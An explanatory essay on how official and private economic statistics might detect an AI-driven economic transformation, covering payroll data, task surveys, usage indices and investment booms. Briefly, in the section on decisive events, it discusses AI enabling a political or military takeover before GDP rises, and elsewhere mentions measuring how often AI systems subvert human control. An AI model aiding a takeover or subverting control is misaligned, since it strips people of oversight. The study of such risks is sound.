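One of the added indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up with the owners of capital instead of with workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines could make more machines without human labor. The figure is flat or falling slightly. In an earlier version of the page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautioned that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

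### Watching for changes in sequence

Soto and colleagues propose a panel of public indicators based on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. They expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then businesses to invest in it and adopt it widely, and finally national productivity and employment to change.

One indicator of capability is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research organization, estimates this length through tests. In mid-2026 it was doubling every several months, but the tests mainly cover software and machine learning. Indicators of cost include the prices of AI chips and Korea's export prices for memory chips. Two Korean companies supply about 70% of the world's output of the main type of memory chip, so Korean trade statistics could show a shortage before US investment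 data do.

For investment and adoption, the panel includes company spending, data center construction, computer purchases, US chip production and the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. For the final stage, it compares productivity growth between industries more and less exposed to AI, and follows young people's unemployment and job openings in the information industry.

Soto and colleagues would see any of three developments as a possible sign of broader change: a lasting shift in employment among workers exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany the capital spending, or a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. In July 2026 they concluded that the US economy was still in a "buildout phase".

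Requiring productivity or employment data to confirm what investment data suggest should reduce false alarms, but it also delays the warning. The panel has no numerical thresholds, so nobody can calculate how often it would have been wrong in the past. It could also miss a transformation that happens in a different order, such as one in which AI companies automate their own research before most other businesses use AI widely.

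The employment part of the panel needs more detail than official monthly data provide. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from ADP to follow 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Since then, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown in both groups of occupations.

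A decline like this would barely affect national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and 38% of all jobs in the sample were in the most exposed fifth of occupations. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations would be about 2.8% of all workers, and a 3.8% fall in their number would reduce total employment by 0.1%. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the government's monthly household survey is too small to study groups such as young programmers.

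The payroll evidence is not conclusive either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's analysis includes only firms that stayed in the data for five years, so it misses young people hired by start-ups. Goldschlag cites two studies that found the decline in AI-exposed jobs began before the release of ChatGPT, and a third in which remote work predicts the fall in early-career hiring better than AI does.

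### Measuring tasks and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that conventional economic statistics reveal transformations "only with long lags", because agencies have to update their categories, surveys and even concepts first. In their example of the steam engine, tables of inputs and outputs from the Industrial Revolution would have recorded more engines and more cotton, but not the move of work from homes and workshops to factories. To see that, statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

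A modern equivalent is a news organization where AI drafts routine articles and a smaller staff edits them. The remaining staff keep the occupation code for journalists and editors, although their jobs have changed. Coyle and Poquiz want labor surveys to ask which tasks people do and how long they spend on them. They also want measures of outcomes, such as whether a health service diagnoses patients more accurately.

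Measuring outcomes matters because AI can make people better off while reducing measured output. If a free chatbot correctly tells someone that a rash is harmless, the person avoids a $100 appointment, and GDP falls by $100 unless the patient spends the money on something else or the clinic uses the time for other paid work. A government watching only GDP could mistake widespread gains of this kind for a weak economy.

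Task surveys would help explain a transformation, but they may not give early warning of one. Agencies would need several rounds of answers to learn how much change is normal, and they would also have to update the list of tasks. Workers may not notice AI built into their software. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is for managers to separate AI's effects from those of other changes they have made. Similarly, better diagnoses could come from new scanners or more doctors rather than AI.

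### Adding records from AI companies

In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a quicker measure. AI companies already meter how much text, code or imagery their models produce. The companies would convert these amounts to a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without identifying customers. Statistical agencies would combine the totals with surveys in a "Generative AI Intensity Index".

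Such an index would show how heavily businesses use AI, which yes-or-no surveys can't. If usage in legal services grew tenfold in a few months, governments could look for effects on lawyers' jobs before the annual employment tables appeared. The index could also help economists judge whether a rise in productivity came from AI or from ordinary layoffs.

The amount of AI output is a poor measure of its importance, though. Models' answers have been getting longer, so the index could rise even if people asked no more questions. It would also be hard to attribute output to industries. If a law firm uses a research tool built on another company's model, the model's developer may know only that its customer is a software company. The index would also miss output from models that businesses download and run on their own servers.

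Brookings suggests that heavy AI use alongside weak productivity growth could mean that official statistics are missing benefits. It could equally mean that much of the use is not very valuable, and the index alone could not show which explanation is right. The economist Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that unmeasured gains from digital technology would have to be implausibly large to explain the US productivity slowdown. Brookings replies that his calculation focused on three computer-related industries, whereas generative AI is spreading much more widely. This is a reason to repeat the calculation, though it does not show that there are unmeasured gains.

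Goldschlag recommends that AI companies give agencies confidential information about their business customers, so that agencies don't have to rely on totals the companies calculate themselves. The agencies could match these customers to official records and compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring at other firms. They could also see which kinds of firms are missing from the companies' data. This would make the results more trustworthy, but matching records takes time, which could reduce the speed that makes usage data attractive.

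### Could decisive events come before GDP rises?

All these proposals look for AI's effects in the wider economy. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that these effects could appear too late. He considers the most important event to be a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen years before growth in world GDP accelerates, he argues, though he accepts that it could also happen afterward.

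AI could enable a political or military takeover before it has much effect on GDP. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. A takeover can also happen faster than companies can design products and build factories, which may take years. Governments might keep the best systems secret, in which case nobody would sell their services and little of their value would appear in GDP.

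Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. They ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. A critic replied that world figures can hide earlier growth in individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better guide, but thought most of the argument still held.

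The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the conclusion, according to Kokotajlo's later review of the post. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and raise growth before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but was not persuaded.

The data for 2026 give some support to the idea that economic effects lag well behind capability. Models have improved quickly, yet most US employers still do not report using AI, and economists have found little effect on national productivity. This suggests that normal GDP growth should not reassure anyone worried about what the most capable systems could do, though it doesn't show that a decisive event will come before the economic effects. The argument applies less to other official figures, because statisticians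 already count the chips, buildings and electricity needed to build and run such systems.

### Three ways a transformation could begin

The table shows how official US statistics would probably respond to three different paths.

| Path | Official series likely to move first | Series likely to stay flat | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | Business use of AI, software investment | GDP growth, productivity growth, unemployment | AI's effect is smaller than normal variation |
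| Automated AI research in a few companies | Computer imports, data center construction, electricity use | GDP growth beyond the spending itself, employment | BEA values research at cost, and AI labs employ few people |
| Fast automation in many occupations | Hiring of young workers, job openings, labor's share of income | GDP growth at first | Replacing workers adds to GDP only when total output rises |

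**Gradual adoption.** In a February 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a path on which AI spreads widely but slowly enough to avoid mass unemployment, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). The Census Bureau's survey would record the spread within weeks. Businesses' AI subscriptions would add little to GDP directly. If AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, economists might argue for a decade about whether it had. A late warning would do less harm on this path than on the others, since workers and governments would have more time to adjust.

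**Automated AI research.** The imaginary lab from earlier spent $40 million on staff and $60 million on rented computing to develop a model. Suppose it gives most of its research to AI agents and spends $10 million on staff and $90 million on computing instead. BEA would still record $100 million of investment. The lab's value added would fall by $30 million, and that of the cloud company and its suppliers would rise by the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged. Even if the lab made ten times as much progress for its money, the accounts would not change until it sold better products.

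Employment figures would show almost nothing, because 10,000 researchers are less than 0.01% of US workers. Server imports and electricity use might surge, but they would also surge if the labs simply had more customers. To tell the difference, outsiders would need information from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI research spending, which in this example rises from 60% to 90% if computing counts as capital. A higher capital share is ambiguous on its own, because it could reflect more expensive chips. The paper also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control.

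If many businesses automated quickly, labor's share of income and the number of hours worked would fall before GDP rose. For example, a bank might replace ten clerks, who cost $1 million a year, with an AI service that costs $200,000, while its sales stay the same. The bank's value added would fall by $200,000 and the AI company's would rise by the same amount, so GDP wouldn't change. But pay would fall by $1 million and the bank's surplus would rise by $800,000. GDP could fall for a time if people who lost their jobs cut their spending. It would grow once the clerks found other work or the bank used AI to expand.

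According to Gioino (2026), one of Barr's other scenarios was a "jobless boom". Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and lower labor's share of income. The earliest sign may be that businesses stop hiring, which Soto and colleagues suggest is already affecting some young workers. Weekly claims for unemployment insurance might not reflect this, because people looking for their first job generally can't claim.

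Weak hiring combined with growing output would also produce many false alarms. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the gap between output growth and employment growth has been at least 2 percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Yet the economist Stephen Brown, quoted in Fortune (2026), saw rising output and falling employment in the technology industries as a sign that AI was contributing heavily to productivity growth. His evidence is more specific to AI, but he acknowledged that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

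### How an investment boom can look like transformation

In two hypothetical countries, GDP normally grows by 2% a year, and spending on domestically made data centers adds half a point to growth for three years. In the first country, AI then makes businesses more productive, and growth stays at 2.5%. In the second, few people want the new services, companies cut data center spending back to its old level in the fourth year, and growth falls to 0.5%. After four years, GDP in the second country is back on its old path. Nobody could have told the two countries apart by their growth rates during the first three years.

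Other statistics could also mislead. Because BEA values AI models at cost, a lab's spending on a model raises GDP even if nobody uses it. Training the model also raises electricity use and the cloud company's revenue, although the lab may be paying its bills with investors' money. Investment, electricity use and cloud revenue could therefore look like three separate signs of transformation when all three reflect investors' optimism.

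The risk of a painful reversal is substantial. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Their large investments show that executives expect those profits, but they can be wrong.

Sales of AI services to households, governments and foreign customers are better evidence of lasting gains than construction, because these buyers pay to use the services. Productivity growth in industries that buy AI would be better evidence still if it continued after construction slowed, but both kinds of evidence come late. A collapse in investment would not prove that AI had failed, since the internet went on to change the economy after technology shares crashed in 2000.

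### Measures from outside the statistical agencies

Private organizations produce several measures that could give earlier warning than GDP, but each has weaknesses that official statistics largely avoid.

| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Openness | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Often within weeks of a model's release | Selected tasks, often in software | Testers can publish their methods, but developers control access to unreleased models | Developers benefit from high scores |
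| Computing capacity | Months | Most large data centers, but not what they are used for | Partly public, with many private estimates | Companies may announce more than they build |
| Company revenue | Quarterly for listed companies | Worldwide sales, often mixed with other products | Audited totals, but little detail about AI | Companies have reasons to describe more of their sales as AI |
| Usage and payment records | Days to months | One company's customers | Usually only summaries | Companies can choose what to publish and when to stop |

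Capability tests come closest to an early warning, since AI has to be able to do a job before it can transform it. But they produce many false alarms about the economy, because a model that passes a test may still be too expensive or unreliable for a business to use. Chan and colleagues add that test scores may not show how much of their own research AI companies have automated.

Computing capacity is harder to exaggerate once a data center is running, because outsiders can count chips and power stations. Capacity roughly limits how much AI the economy can use at once, but better algorithms raise that limit without new construction. Revenue better reflects what customers value, although it misses free services and can fall when competition lowers prices.

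Usage and payment records are detailed and available quickly. Goldschlag reports that 26% of business customers of Ramp, a payments company, paid for AI in January 2025, rising to 48% in February 2026. Because these customers are not typical of American businesses, the increase may be more informative than the percentages themselves. Even the increase can mislead if Ramp's mix of customers changes over time.

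The Census Bureau is catching up slowly. Goldschlag reports that its main annual business survey for 2025 is set to ask companies in many industries how much they spend on AI. This would give a dollar figure from a representative sample, but as of mid-2026 the Bureau had published results only for 2023. Goldschlag also recommends adding occupations to the Bureau's quarterly employment data, which come from unemployment insurance records. The data cover millions of workers and appear after about three quarters, so researchers could use them to check the payroll evidence on young workers, but they would arrive too late to provide the first warning.

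The greatest gap is in information about AI research itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that AI companies track how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often they fail and how much of the code AI writes. Most of this information is confidential, so the companies are in the best position to notice that research is speeding up. They also have reasons not to publish it, since doing so could help competitors or invite regulation. Chan and colleagues want independent organizations to track such measures as well, with support from governments.
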